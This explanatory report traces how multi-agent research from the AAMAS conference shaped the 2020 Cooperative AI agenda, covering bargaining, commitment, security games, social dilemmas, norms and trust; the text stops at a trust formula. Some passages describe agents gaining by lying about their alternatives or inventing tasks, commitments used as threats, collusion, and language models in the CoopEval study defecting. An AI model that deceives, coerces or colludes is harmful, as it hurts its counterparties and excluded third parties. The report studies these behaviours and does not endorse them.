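# How AAMAS Research Shaped the Cooperative AI Agenda and the Cooperative AI Foundation

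## The agent conference, the 2020 paper and the debt it states

Cooperative AI is AI research meant to help people and machines find ways to improve their joint welfare. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) named the field and set out its first research programme. Seven of the paper's eight authors worked at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. A charity, the Cooperative AI Foundation (CAIF), grew out of the paper. Researchers on multi-agent systems had already worked for decades on much of the field's subject matter, including programs that bargain with one another, follow norms and judge whom to trust. Their main meeting since 2002 has been the International Conference on Autonomous Agents and Multiagent Systems (AAMAS).

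### AAMAS and its forerunners

In this field, an agent is a program or robot that senses its surroundings, decides what to do and acts, without a person directing each step. A multi-agent system is a set of agents that share an environment, where each agent's result depends on what the others do. The agents may share an owner, like a team of rescue robots, or act for owners with different aims, like bidding programs in an auction. Endriss, Nowé and colleagues (2021) gathered senior members' recollections in *Autonomous Agents and Multiagent Systems* for the conference's twentieth edition. One, Maria Gini of the University of Minnesota, writes that the words "autonomy" and "agent" came together in 1997, with the first Autonomous Agents conference. The point was that intelligence includes deciding how to act in the world as well as reasoning about it.

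AAMAS began as a merger of the International Conference on Autonomous Agents, the International Conference on Multi-Agent Systems (ICMAS) and the International Workshop on Agent Theories, Architectures, and Languages (ATAL). The first joint event, in Bologna in 2002, was also the sixth Autonomous Agents, the fifth ICMAS and the ninth ATAL, according to AAMAS's *Past Events*. Gini recalls that the Autonomous Agents people built complete systems, the distributed AI researchers cared more about theory, and ATAL was the smallest group. They merged to avoid splitting the field among too many small conferences. The non-profit International Foundation for Autonomous Agents and Multiagent Systems (IFAAMAS) runs the conference. Its official journal, *Autonomous Agents and Multi-Agent Systems*, has appeared since 1998. The 2021 conference was held online and had over 1,000 registered participants.

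Gini also observes that the agent community has worked on algorithms and theories but, unlike the machine learning community, not much on data. Victor Lesser of the University of Massachusetts, another contributor to Endriss and colleagues, doubts that the agent community's sub-disciplines learn much from each other, and asks whether researchers in one know the important results in another. Both think well of the conference, and both criticisms relate to gaps that the Cooperative AI agenda set out to close.

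### From first draft to foundation

Dafoe and colleagues date their first draft to August 2019. The planners of a workshop on the subject began circulating a statement of its aims to possible co-organisers on 4 June 2020 and published it on 1 September. The workshop took place on 12 December at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, and the paper is dated 15 December.

Most of the authors had a background in multi-agent research, but they chose a venue for machine learning researchers and described their perspective as that of people "especially impressed by and immersed in the achievements of deep learning". Their subjects were still largely those of the agent community. The workshop's announcement, *Cooperative AI* (Graepel, Amodei and colleagues, 2020), invited papers on trust and reputation, negotiation and bargaining agents, team formation, commitment problems, and agent societies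 and institutions.

Within five months of the paper, a commentary in *Nature* on 4 May 2021 introduced the Cooperative AI Foundation, with a commitment of $15 million from the Center for Emerging Risk Research, a Swiss non-profit. The funder is now called Macroscopic Ventures, according to EA Forum's *Cooperative AI Foundation*. The Centre for the Governance of AI, where Dafoe worked, states in its *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* that the paper resulted in the foundation's creation.

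### Kinds of interest, and four capabilities

The agenda starts from how far the parties' interests agree. Under pure common interest, whatever raises one party's payoff raises the others' too, while under pure conflict, as in chess, it lowers the other's. Between these lie mixed-motive situations, where interests partly agree and partly conflict. Cooperation is possible everywhere except in pure conflict, which Dafoe and colleagues argue is rare. There are 144 distinct games in which two players have two options each and rank the four outcomes from best to worst, and the overwhelming majority contain some common interest. Adding a third player makes pure conflict rarer still, because two of the three can usually gain by combining against the other. This count doesn't show how often each kind of game occurs in life, though. Dafoe and colleagues say they believe pure conflict is also rare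 in the real world, but they don't measure it.

"Open Problems in Cooperative AI" names four capabilities that cooperation may require and illustrates them with small games. The first is understanding other agents' beliefs, preferences and likely behaviour. In the example, two researchers must each choose problem C or problem D. The first prefers C whatever the other chooses, but would also like to work together. The second is happy with either problem as long as they work together. Both do best if both choose C, and the second researcher only needs to know the first one's preference to choose it. Without that knowledge, they may end up on different problems, which is worse for both.

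Understanding alone is not enough in the Stag Hunt. Two hunters get 1 each if both hunt the stag, a hunter who hunts hares gets 0, and a hunter who hunts the stag alone gets −1.2. A hunter who thinks the partner will choose the stag with probability *p* expects *p* − 1.2(1 − *p*) from hunting the stag, which is better than hunting hares only if *p* is above about 0.55. Both can therefore know every payoff and still choose hares. Communication, the second capability, solves this problem. If a hunter announces "stag" and the partner believes it, the partner will hunt the stag, so the hunter does best by hunting it too.

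Talk is less effective when players' interests conflict. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players get 1 each if both cooperate and 0 each if both defect, while a lone defector gets 1.5 and leaves the other with −0.5. Defecting gives a player 0.5 more whatever the other does, so a bare promise to cooperate is worthless. Commitment, which means binding one's own future action, changes the incentives. If one player can commit to cooperate exactly when the other does, the other gets 1 by cooperating and 0 by defecting, so it cooperates.

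Institutions, the last of the four, are rules that supply what the players cannot easily make for themselves. They range from conventions, such as which side of the road to drive on, to norms, which add informal sanctions, to courts and voting systems. An institution can change the players' payoffs, or it can make them meet again, so that defecting now leaves them worse off later. The workshop statement of September 2020 grouped "bargains and institutions" together, but the December paper has no heading for bargaining. It gives bargaining one paragraph under institutions and negotiation another under communication, which is little space for a subject on which agent researchers had spent so much effort.

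Dafoe and colleagues concede that these capabilities can do harm. Firms that cooperate on prices are colluding against their customers, and the skill that makes promises credible also makes threats credible. Still, they hypothesize that large and widely shared gains in cooperative skill are good on balance. They argue that gains in coercive skill tend to cancel out when everyone has them, whereas gains in cooperative skill add up. They compare coercive skill to chess lessons, which leave two players about evenly matched as before if both take them. They admit that the argument is weaker where coercion destroys things instead of moving wealth from one party to another.

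### What the paper says it owes

Dafoe and colleagues acknowledge that they wrote their review of earlier work "with a heavy bias towards multi-agent research". The review starts with the simulations of the 1970s and 1980s, which borrowed from game theory and theories of emergence. In the 1990s and early 2000s, researchers turned to designing agents for inherently distributed problems, including auctions, disaster response and negotiation. Later work had agents learn to communicate and collaborate.

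One article gets more than a place in a list. In 1997 Sarit Kraus, an agent researcher at Bar-Ilan University in Israel, published a survey of negotiation and cooperation among agents. Kraus argued for studying mixed-motive problems as well as those of pure common interest, called for an interdisciplinary approach, and sorted the existing work along several dimensions. Going by the 2020 paper's summary, these are:

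- how far the agents' interests agree
- whether there is room to build institutions
- how many agents take part
- whether they are machines or people
- what communication and computation cost, and what they can achieve

The authors say that these dimensions will recur in their own paper, and its outline confirms this. The degree of common interest and the kinds of agents are two of the four dimensions they use to describe opportunities to cooperate. Communication and institutions are two of their four capabilities. For a third capability, understanding, they point to another survey of agent research, by Liviu Panait and Sean Luke (2005), and its problem of "teammate modeling", or working out what a partner will do. The remaining capability, commitment, has no precursor in this part of the review.

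Dafoe and colleagues qualify the acknowledgement by writing that progress had been slow in some areas because the problems are so complex. Agent researchers had long held that open systems, in which many different agents come and go, need agents that can learn; the review cites a 2003 roadmap on this point. Deep learning had since made learning agents far more capable, and Dafoe and colleagues took that as the reason to return to the old problems in 2020. On this account, agent research supplied the questions and many of the concepts, and machine learning was to supply new methods for working on them.

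### Why a separate field

Dafoe and colleagues argue that Cooperative AI is distinct from multi-agent research. They treat a research field as a bet on where useful conversations lie, and their bet was that work on cooperation lacked a common goal, a shared vocabulary and regular contact with the other sciences that study it. They add that labels such as "multi-agent AI" or "game theory" do not convey any social purpose. They also wanted the new field to focus less on zero-sum games, where one side's gain is the other's loss, and more on social dilemmas, where everyone would gain if all cooperated but temptation or fear gives each party a reason not to.

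The 2020 paper used citations to measure how much attention zero-sum games receive. It sorted multi-agent papers by the type of interest involved, using keywords such as "chess", "social dilemma" and "coalitional", and then looked at which types were cited in several fields. In machine learning and reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and reward), around 10–15% of citations to multi-agent papers were to work on pure conflict, compared with 2% in economics papers and 4% in other multi-agent papers.

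The authors call the keywords "a rough proxy" and give no error rate. A paper can mention chess without being about chess. But a gap of between two and a half and seven and a half times is hard to explain by misclassification alone, unless the keywords fail much more often in one field than in another. The gap shows where machine learning researchers' attention went compared with that of researchers in neighbouring fields. They didn't necessarily ignore cooperation, since even in their papers 85–90% of multi-agent citations went elsewhere. Nor was the attention necessarily wasted, since two-player zero-sum games are unusually easy to solve, and counterfactual regret minimisation, a method from computer poker, later improved play in mixed-motive games.

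The 4% figure weakens the case for a field separate from multi-agent research. Agent researchers outside machine learning had not focused heavily on zero-sum problems, so the call to turn towards social dilemmas was mainly a correction to machine learning. If multi-agent research had a bias, it was towards problems of pure common interest. "Open Problems in Cooperative AI" says that much of the field's work probably deals with such problems, and notes that Panait and Luke's survey was mostly limited to them. Kraus had already objected to that limit in 1997, and had also asked for ties to other disciplines. Compared with agent research, the 2020 agenda differed more in its audience, learning methods and stated social aim than in the problems it covered.

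Cooperative AI differs more clearly from AI alignment. Alignment aims to give an AI system the goals that the human it serves intends. Dafoe and colleagues call this a "vertical" problem because the wishes of one principal, the person the machine acts for, take priority. When alignment succeeds, human and machine have purely common interests, which is an edge case of cooperation. Cooperative AI takes the parties' preferences as given and studies "horizontal" problems, in which the wishes of several principals all count.

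If two companies each send a perfectly obedient AI system to negotiate a contract, neither has a vertical problem, but the talks can still collapse because one system bluffs or because neither can show that it will keep its word. "Open Problems in Cooperative AI" says that alignment research gives relatively little priority to bargaining, credible communication, trust and commitment. Agent researchers had worked on all of these, so their results are much more useful for horizontal problems than for vertical ones. The two kinds of problem overlap in practice, because a machine has to learn what its principal wants before it can bargain well on that person's behalf. The 2020 paper therefore discusses preference learning, a staple of alignment research, under the heading of understanding.

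### The debt in the bibliography

Counting references gives a cruder measure. Of the roughly 475 entries in the bibliography of Dafoe and colleagues, 39 (about 8%) come from AAMAS, its journal and its three forerunners, according to a hand count made for this report. The lower rows of the table cover other outlets where agent researchers often publish: a general AI journal, the two big general AI conferences (AAAI and IJCAI) and a meeting on economics and computation.

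| Outlet | Entries |
|---|---|
| AAMAS conference | 17 |
| *Autonomous Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (journal) | 10 |
| Autonomous Agents, ICMAS and ATAL (four each) | 12 |
| **AAMAS and its family** | **39** |
| *Artificial Intelligence* (journal) | 14 |
| AAAI | 13 |
| IJCAI | 7 |
| ACM Conference on Electronic Commerce | 3 |

The ten journal entries are really nine articles, since the bibliography lists one of them under both 2015 and 2017.

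The 8% figure understates what the agenda owes to agent researchers. Kraus's survey appeared in *Artificial Intelligence*, and a university press published *Rules of Encounter* (1994), Jeffrey Rosenschein and Gilad Zlotkin's book on automated negotiation. The 2020 paper cites each of them in five separate places, more than it cites most works, but neither is among the 39. Adding every entry from the lower rows would bring the total to 76, or 16%, but that would include work with no special tie to the agent community, such as an article on the chess computer Deep Blue, and would still leave out the books.

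There is a smaller error in the other direction. Three of the 39 entries, including a 2017 DeepMind study of learning in social dilemmas, share at least one author with the 2020 paper, so they are not entirely the work of outsiders. Counting entries also gives a work that shaped the argument the same weight as one listed among six citations in a row.

Going by their titles, 18 of the 39 papers deal with norms, trust, or negotiation and argument. The 2020 paper's discussion of commitment cites only one of the 39, a 2008 AAMAS paper on security games in which one side commits to a strategy first. The other sources Dafoe and colleagues use there come from political science, economics, legal and computing work on contracts, and game theory from outside the AAMAS family.

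## Bargaining and commitment

Automated bargaining began with computers that had no conflicting interests. In *The Contract Net Protocol*, Smith (1980) proposed a way for a network of computers to share work without a central controller. The computer that hands out a task is its manager, and the computer that takes it on is its contractor. These roles apply only to that task, so a computer can manage one task while working as a contractor on another.

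The procedure has three steps: announcement, bid and award. Smith's example is a network that maps vehicle traffic, in which some computers have processing power but no sensors and others have sensors but little processing power. Computer 25, a manager, announces a task to the whole network. Its message describes the task, limits bidding to computers with sensors in a certain area, lists what a bid must contain and sets a deadline. Just before the deadline, each sensor computer bids to the nearest manager whose announcement it has received. Computer 42's bid gives its position and lists its three sensors. Computer 25 then picks a set of bidders that covers its area with a suitable variety of sensors, and sends computer 42 an award for two of its sensors. A contractor can also split up its task and announce the parts, which makes it a manager too.

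Smith called this negotiation because both sides choose. The sensor computers look for a nearby manager, and the managers look for good coverage. But no computer has a reason to exaggerate what its sensors can do, because they all serve the same purpose. *Mechanism design for automated negotiation, and its application to task oriented domains* (Zlotkin and Rosenschein, 1996) divides the field by whether agents serve the same purpose. Where one designer controls every agent, as in Smith's contract net, the designer can impose whatever behaviour suits the whole system. When the computers of two telephone companies negotiate over sharing their lines, each works for its own company, and a designer can only set rules under which selfish agents find it worthwhile to cooperate. Dafoe and colleagues cite Smith's protocol among work on negotiation and bargaining, although in their own terms it involves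 common interest rather than mixed motives.

### Bargaining by concession

Rosenschein and Zlotkin's *Rules of Encounter* (1994) studied bargaining between selfish agents. Its best-known procedure is the monotonic concession protocol, usually played with the Zeuthen strategy, which is named after the Danish economist Frederik Zeuthen. The book named both, but Endriss (2006) pointed out to students in *Bilateral Negotiation* that the ideas had been around since the 1950s.

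Suppose two programs, A and B, must divide ten hours of computing time. They make offers in whole hours, each values a deal at the number of hours it gets, and both get nothing if the talks fail. In every round, they make their offers simultaneously. After the first round, each must either offer the other more than before or repeat its last offer. They reach a deal when one program offers the other at least as much as the other claims for itself. If both repeat their last offers in the same round, the talks fail. The talks must end eventually because the number of possible deals is finite and neither program can take back a concession.

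The protocol leaves open who should give way. Zeuthen's answer was to compare how much each side loses by accepting the other's offer with how much it loses if the talks collapse:

risk = (value of own offer − value of the other's offer) / value of own offer

Both values are measured for the agent whose risk is being calculated. The agent with the lower risk concedes just enough that the other must concede next. If the risks are equal, both concede. In the example, A starts by claiming 9 hours, leaving B with 1, and B claims 8, leaving A with 2. A's risk is (9 − 2)/9, or about 0.78, and B's is (8 − 1)/8, or about 0.88, so A concedes first.

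| Round | A claims | B claims | A's risk | B's risk | Who concedes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 8 | 7/9 | 7/8 | A |
| 2 | 8 | 8 | 6/8 | 6/8 | both |
| 3 | 7 | 7 | 4/7 | 4/7 | both |
| 4 | 6 | 6 | 2/6 | 2/6 | both |
| 5 | 5 | 5 | – | – | deal |

The economist John Harsanyi gave the formula a firmer basis, which the AAMAS paper *Monotonic Concession Protocols for Multilateral Negotiation* (Endriss, 2006) summarises. Let *p* be the probability that B will reject A's offer. If A holds out, it expects 9(1 − *p*) hours, and if it accepts B's offer, it gets 2 hours for certain. Accepting is at least as good once *p* reaches 7/9. This value is A's risk, the highest chance of a breakdown that A can rationally tolerate, and the side with the lower risk concedes.

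The rule also determines where the talks end. With a little algebra, one can show that A's risk is no higher than B's exactly when the product of the two sides' values is no higher under A's offer than under B's. In round 1, A's offer gives 9 × 1 = 9 and B's gives 2 × 8 = 16, so A must improve its offer. The product rises to 16, 21, 24 and finally 25 at 5–5, the highest of any division. Game theorists call the deal with the highest product the Nash bargaining solution. Switching to any other deal cannot make one side better off without hurting the other.

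The strategy has a flaw in its last step that appears when the number of hours is odd. Suppose there are nine hours and each side claims five. The risks are equal, so both should concede, and a coin toss then gives one of them five hours and the other four. But if A stands firm while B concedes, A gets five hours for certain, and if both stand firm, they get nothing. Endriss notes that the agents can fix this by choosing at random between conceding and standing firm, though some talks will then fail. With nine hours, each would stand firm one time in nine, and one negotiation in 81 would collapse at that point. *Rules of Encounter* also has a simpler procedure that avoids the problem, in which both sides submit a single offer and the one with the higher product wins. Endriss still studied concessions because they are closer to how people bargain.

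### What bargaining agents must know

Both procedures depend on how much each deal is worth to each side, and they work as intended only if the agents report this truthfully. Suppose B falsely claims that it could get two hours of computing time elsewhere if the talks failed. Then only the hours beyond two count as B's gain, and the product is highest when B gets six hours and A four, which gives B one hour more than it would have received by telling the truth.

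Zlotkin and Rosenschein worked out when such lies benefit agents that trade tasks, such as deliveries. They found that lying never helps in what they call concave domains, where an extra task adds less work the more tasks an agent already has, as long as the deals are all-or-nothing, meaning that a lottery picks one agent to do everything. In a wider class of domains, where doing two sets of tasks together never takes more work than doing them separately, an agent can often gain by inventing a task, even without full information about the other agent's goals. Whether agents have reason to be honest therefore depends on the kind of work and the form of the deal, which a designer can check before deploying the agents.

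"Concession" becomes ambiguous when more than two agents negotiate. Endriss lists seven possible meanings, including an offer that is better for every other agent, one that is better for at least one of them, and one that raises the others' total utility. Six of these guarantee that the negotiation will end. The exception is an offer that has to be better for only one other agent, because an agent can then alternate forever between offers that favour different opponents. Bargaining in pairs doesn't solve the problem, because it can miss deals that benefit everyone. Suppose three agents sit in a circle and each holds its second-favourite item, while the agent on its left has its favourite and the agent on its right has its least favourite. No two of them would both want to swap, but a three-way exchange gives everyone their favourite.

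All these procedures take the agents' goals and the list of possible deals as fixed. In argument-based negotiation, agents exchange reasons as well as offers. If B explains that it needs eight hours because its job must finish tonight, A may reply that its own job can wait, and they can agree on a two-night deal that neither had proposed. Dafoe and colleagues cite two AAMAS papers on the subject. Peter McBurney, Simon Parsons and Michael Wooldridge (2002) proposed criteria for judging the rules by which agents argue, and Antonis Kakas and Pavlos Moraitis (2006) used argument to let agents adapt their bargaining. Exchanging reasons can widen the range of deals, but B can lie about a deadline as easily as about an alternative.

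### Binding promises

In the stand-off over nine hours, an agent that could visibly make itself unable to concede would win. An agent can use a commitment device to change its own incentives, for example through a penalty for breaking its word, or to remove one of its own options, as burning one's boats rules out retreat.

Dafoe and colleagues classify commitments by whether one party can make them alone (unilateral) or needs the others' consent (multilateral), and by whether they hold whatever happens (unconditional) or depend on what others do (conditional). A large firm that adopts a technical standard makes a unilateral, unconditional commitment that smaller firms can plan around. A contract to pay on delivery is multilateral and conditional. Some American states have each bound themselves to give their electoral votes to the winner of the national popular vote if enough other states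 do the same. Once enough have joined, these separate conditional promises combine to work like one joint, unconditional commitment.

Only a conditional promise to cooperate solves the Prisoner's Dilemma, because if one player promises to cooperate no matter what, the other still does better by defecting. Conditional promises are harder to construct because the commitment device must respond to the other player's move. Dafoe and colleagues suggest building such devices from reputations, trusted third parties, contracts or tamper-proof hardware.

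*Program Equilibrium* (Moshe Tennenholtz, 2004) studies games in which each player submits a computer program that can read the other player's program before it moves. One such program cooperates if the other program is identical to it and defects otherwise. If both players submit this program in the Prisoner's Dilemma, both cooperate and get 1. If one player submits anything else, the other's program defects and the player who switched gets at most 0, so neither has a reason to switch. However, even an extra space in one program's text would make both defect. Later researchers looked for more robust versions, including programs that cooperate when they can prove that the other will. Tennenholtz's article appeared in a game theory journal, not at AAMAS.

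### The best strategy to commit to

Vincent Conitzer and Tuomas Sandholm (2006) asked what a player should commit to if the other player will see the commitment and respond to it. In the game below, the leader chooses the row and the follower chooses the column, and the leader's payoff is listed first.

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Up** | 1, 1 | 3, 0 |
| **Down** | 0, 0 | 2, 1 |

Without commitment, the leader plays Up, which gives it 1 more than Down whatever the follower does. The follower knows this and plays Left, so each gets 1. If the leader can commit to Down, the follower does best by playing Right, and the leader gets 2.

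The leader does better still by committing to a random mix. Suppose it plays Down with probability *q*. The follower expects 1 − *q* from Left and *q* from Right, so it is willing to play Right once *q* is at least one half. The leader then expects 3(1 − *q*) + 2*q*, or 3 − *q*, so it wants the lowest *q* that still leads the follower to play Right. That is an even mix, which gives the leader 2.5. At exactly one half the follower is indifferent, and the usual convention is to assume that it chooses what is best for the leader. The result barely changes without this assumption, because a *q* slightly above one half gives the leader almost as much and makes Right strictly better for the follower.

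Conitzer and Sandholm's method applies the same reasoning to larger games. For each of the follower's actions, a computer finds the leader's best mix among those that make that action the follower's best reply. Each search is a linear program, a type of optimisation problem that computers solve quickly. The leader then picks the best of the results, which here is 2.5 from the program for Right, compared with 1 from the program for Left.

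A guard patrolling an airport has the same problem but doesn't know what kind of attacker is watching. *Playing Games for Security* (Paruchuri, Pearce and colleagues, 2008) extended the method to followers of unknown type. The standard approach treats every combination of the types' responses as a single action. With ten types of attacker and five targets, that makes 5¹⁰, or nearly ten million, actions, each needing its own linear program. But each type responds only to the guard's mix, not to the other types. The paper's algorithm, DOBSS, therefore gives each type its own choice of target and weights the results by how likely the type is. It solves one larger program, which in this case has 50 yes-or-no variables. The problem remains NP-hard, meaning that no known method is fast in every case.

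DOBSS was the core of ARMOR, a system that has randomised road checkpoints and dog patrols at Los Angeles International Airport since August 2007. Pita, Jain and colleagues (2008) presented ARMOR at the same AAMAS conference in *Deployed ARMOR Protection*. According to *Approximation Methods for Infinite Bayesian Stackelberg Games* (Kiekintveld, Marecki and Tambe, 2011), the Federal Air Marshals Service was also using software based on this kind of game by 2011.

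This agent research has a practical result, but guards and attackers have little to cooperate about. The small game above shows why that matters for the Cooperative AI agenda. Committing to Down raises the leader's payoff from 1 to 2 and leaves the follower's at 1. Committing to the even mix gives the leader 2.5 and the follower 0.5. An algorithm that finds the leader's best commitment will return the mix, even though the joint payoff is 3 in both cases and the leader's extra half point comes entirely from the follower.

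### Threats

The game of Chicken shows that commitment can support threats as well as promises. Two drivers head towards each other, and each wants the other to swerve. If both swerve, each gets a payoff of 1. A driver who visibly cannot steer gets 1.5 and leaves the other with 0.5. If both disable their steering at the same moment, they crash and each gets 0.

Dafoe and colleagues hypothesize that widely shared cooperative skill is good on balance, partly because gains in coercive skill cancel out. They also point out that cooperation by definition benefits those who take part, while harm to outsiders is a side effect that they think will usually be smaller. This second argument is plausible when nearly everyone takes part, but much weaker for a cartel, whose profits come from the people it excludes. Dafoe and colleagues accept that the balance depends on the social context.

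They also appeal to history. Cells joined into organisms and tribes into states, and the larger cooperative structures seem to have been more effective than smaller, parasitic ones. But this is evidence only about which structures win, and an empire can outcompete its neighbours without making them better off.

In response to the concern about destructive threats, they point to nuclear deterrence. They argue that leaders with nuclear weapons have been much more cautious towards each other, and that the world has not seen more destruction since these weapons appeared. But this evidence comes from a single history, and one failure of deterrence would reverse the conclusion. The hypothesis also assumes that the skills spread widely, so it doesn't apply to a period in which one party can make binding threats and the others can't yet answer them.

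A more practical suggestion is to favour skills that help cooperation more than coercion. Dafoe and colleagues ask whether the ability to make multilateral commitments, such as contracts, is one of these skills. A good reason to think so is that nobody signs a contract that only makes them worse off. In the leader's game, a follower with a veto would refuse the even mix, which gives it 0.5 instead of 1, but would have no reason to refuse Down. However, a veto doesn't protect people outside the contract, since two firms can agree to fix prices without asking their customers. It may also fail to protect a party under threat, who may sign almost anything.

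### A test with AI models

With language models, researchers can compare such devices using the same agents throughout. In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B, and Gemini 3 Flash both with and without reasoning. They told each model to maximise its own points. Conitzer was one of the study's two senior advisers.

The models played four social dilemmas, including the Prisoner's Dilemma and a three-player game in which each player can contribute to a common pot or free-ride. In the Trust Game, one player decides whether to invest and the other whether to share the returns. In the Traveler's Dilemma, two players each name a price from $2 to $5. Both receive the lower price, but the player who named it gets $2 extra and the other loses $2, so each wants to undercut the other until both name $2.

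Tewolde and colleagues then added four mechanisms that could make cooperation worthwhile. With repetition, the same players had an 80% chance of meeting again after each round. With reputation, players met new partners and saw those partners' records. With a mediator, players could delegate their decision to a third party whose plan everyone knew. For example, the mediator might cooperate for both players if both delegated, but defect for a player who delegated alone. With a contract, players could agree on payments that depended on their actions. The models proposed the mediators and contracts and voted on which to use.

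In the results, 0 is the payoff when everyone defects and 1 is the payoff when everyone cooperates. The last column gives the average after a simulation in which higher-scoring models gradually replaced lower-scoring ones.

| Device | Average payoff | After selection |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Reputation, including partners' earlier partners | 0.23 | – |
| Reputation, partner's own record | 0.32 | – |
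| Repetition | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Mediator | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contract | 0.80 | 1.00 |

Without any device, every model except GPT-4o defected nearly all the time. Tewolde and colleagues prove that repetition, mediators, contracts and the fuller kind of reputation can all sustain full cooperation among rational players, so theory alone gave no reason to expect such large differences. In the same theory, rational players can also all keep defecting, and the outcome depends on what they expect of each other.

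Selection helped largely because it removed models that handled the devices badly. GPT-4o scored 0.24 with a mediator, and in some cases it recognised the best action but still chose at random to "stay unpredictable". The scores near 1 therefore apply to a population of capable models, and the first column better reflects what to expect when people use good and bad models side by side.

Mediators and contracts, the two most effective devices, both let players refuse. This fits the suggestion about multilateral commitments, as does an earlier economics result cited by Tewolde and colleagues. Unilateral promises of payment do not produce cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma, so later work required the other side to accept them. But the study enforced the models' commitments automatically and didn't test whether the models would use commitments to threaten each other.

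The contracts also made the division of payoffs an issue again. Gemini without reasoning had an average payoff of 1.14, more than it would have earned if everyone had cooperated, while Claude averaged 0.56, with a wide margin of error. Tewolde and colleagues describe Claude as sometimes "overly nice" under contracts. This weakness mattered less once selection had left fewer models that defected.

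## Social dilemmas, norms and trust

In the games so far, a player cooperates or defects in a single move, but most real dilemmas involve many decisions over time. A fishing crew, for example, decides every day where to fish and how much to catch, and it can carry out a greedy or a restrained plan well or badly. *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues, 2017), presented at AAMAS, brought social dilemmas into games of this kind. Joel Leibo and Thore Graepel co-wrote both this paper and the 2020 paper.

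### Dilemmas that take time

The starting point is a standard definition for games with one move. R is what each player gets when both cooperate, and P is what each gets when both defect. A player who cooperates alone gets S, and a player who defects alone gets T. The game is a social dilemma if it meets three conditions:

- R is greater than both P and S.
- 2R is greater than T + S, so cooperating together beats taking turns to exploit each other.
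- There is greed (T is greater than R), fear (P is greater than S), or both.

The payoffs that Dafoe and colleagues use for their three best-known games give these results:

| Game | R | P | S | T | 2R and T + S | Greed | Fear |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 1 | 0 | −0.5 | 1.5 | 2 > 1 | yes | yes |
| Chicken | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 2 = 2 | yes | no |
| Stag Hunt | 1 | 0 | −1.2 | 0 | 2 > −1.2 | no | yes |

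Strictly speaking, this version of Chicken fails the second condition, because two drivers who take turns swerving do as well on average as two who always swerve. Leibo and colleagues use payoffs of 3, 0, 1 and 4, which satisfy it.

In a longer game, cooperation is a property of a policy, the rule a player uses to choose actions based on what it sees. Leibo and colleagues measure some behaviour, such as how often a player attacks, and use cut-offs to classify policies as cooperative or defecting. They then have the policies play each other and average the total rewards to get values for R, P, S and T. If these values meet the conditions above, the game is a sequential social dilemma.

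They tried this on two video games. In one, Gathering, two players collect apples worth one point each, which grow back after a delay. A player can also fire a beam, and two hits remove the other player for a while. Hitting earns no points. Each player was a small neural network that learned by trial and error and treated the other player as part of its surroundings. After 40 million steps of training, the players fired often where apples were scarce and removal lasted a long time, and much less where apples were plentiful.

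When Gathering produced a dilemma, it was usually a Prisoner's Dilemma. Greed comes from the chance to take all the apples. Fear arises because a peaceful player facing an aggressive one gets no time alone with the apples, whereas two aggressive players each get some by repeatedly removing each other.

In the game Wolfpack, two wolves chase a prey. When one catches it, every wolf within a certain distance gets a reward, and the reward is larger if both are there. The wolves hunted together more when this bonus or the distance was larger. Some wolves met first and then hunted together, while others found the prey and waited for their partner. Depending on the settings, the payoffs formed a Prisoner's Dilemma, Chicken or a Stag Hunt.

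Giving the players larger networks made them more aggressive in Gathering but more cooperative in Wolfpack. In each game the extra capacity went into the behaviour that was harder to learn, since aiming a beam at a moving rival is harder than picking apples, and hunting together is harder than hunting alone. A payoff table can't show this difference because both games can reduce to the same Prisoner's Dilemma. The games were simple and the networks tiny by today's standards, but the result is a good reason to doubt that more capable agents will always be more cooperative, or always less.

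Dafoe and colleagues cite the study only once, as an example of research on cooperation among artificial agents. Its influence is wider, since they describe games that extend over time and space as the state of the art for studying how learning agents develop norms. *SocialJax* (Guo, Shi and colleagues, 2025), which Leibo co-authored, has since presented a faster set of such games, with checks that each one is a dilemma.

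### Gifts

Players in Gathering can harm but not reward each other. In *Gifting in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (AAMAS 2020), Andrei Lupu and Doina Precup added an action that let agents sharing a resource give reward to each other. In one version, the giver lost as much reward as it gave. In others, gifts came out of a separate budget, which was either fixed or grew as the agent earned rewards.

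In the Prisoner's Dilemma above, a gift of more than 0.5 in return for cooperating outweighs the gain from defecting. If both players give, the gifts cancel out and each still gets 1. But once the other player has cooperated, the giver does better by keeping the gift, so the players need either a binding promise or future rounds. With a free budget, giving doesn't reduce the giver's own payoff, but the giver gains only if the other agent learns from the gift and behaves better later.

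Dafoe and colleagues cite the gifting study because of that delay. In discussing communication, they point out that an agent trying to influence another's learning may not see the effect until much later. *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards* (2026) still cites both Lupu and Precup's study and the one by Leibo and colleagues.

### Rules that agents can break

A group can also agree on rules. Dafoe and colleagues note that agent researchers typically imposed such rules before the agents ran, to reduce the need for negotiation and the risk of conflict. But agents with different owners can each decide whether to obey.

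*Normative System Games* (AAMAS 2007), by Thomas Ågotnes, Wiebe van der Hoek and Michael Wooldridge, turns that decision into a game. The model starts with a map of the system's possible states, with arrows for the moves between them. A set of rules, or normative system, is a list of forbidden arrows. Each agent has a ranked list of goals, written as logical formulas about what can happen, such as "there will never be a collision", and chooses whether to obey the rules and give up its forbidden moves. For each combination of choices, a computer can remove the obedient agents' forbidden arrows and find the highest-ranked goal that each agent achieves. That goal's rank is the agent's payoff.

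Suppose two robots share a narrow corridor, and a rule lets robot A enter only in even minutes and robot B only in odd ones. Collisions are ruled out only if both obey. If ruling them out is both robots' top priority, neither gains by breaking the rule while the other obeys, or by obeying while the other ignores it. But if robot A cares more about being free to enter at any minute than about collisions, it will break the rule whatever B does.

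A designer wants rules that make the agents better off and that each agent will obey as long as the others do. Ågotnes and his co-authors showed that deciding whether such rules exist is also NP-hard. Dafoe and colleagues cite the paper in their discussion of norms, among methods for dealing with agents that don't comply. They want to build on this work with algorithms that predict which norms will have the best effects.

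### Trust from past dealings

A robot that obeys only if the other does needs some idea of what the other will do. TRAVOS, a model that Luke Teacy, Jigar Patel, Nicholas Jennings and Michael Luck published in the AAMAS journal in 2006, estimates this from experience. It counts how often a partner has kept or broken its side of a deal:

trust = (kept + 1) / (kept + broken + 2)

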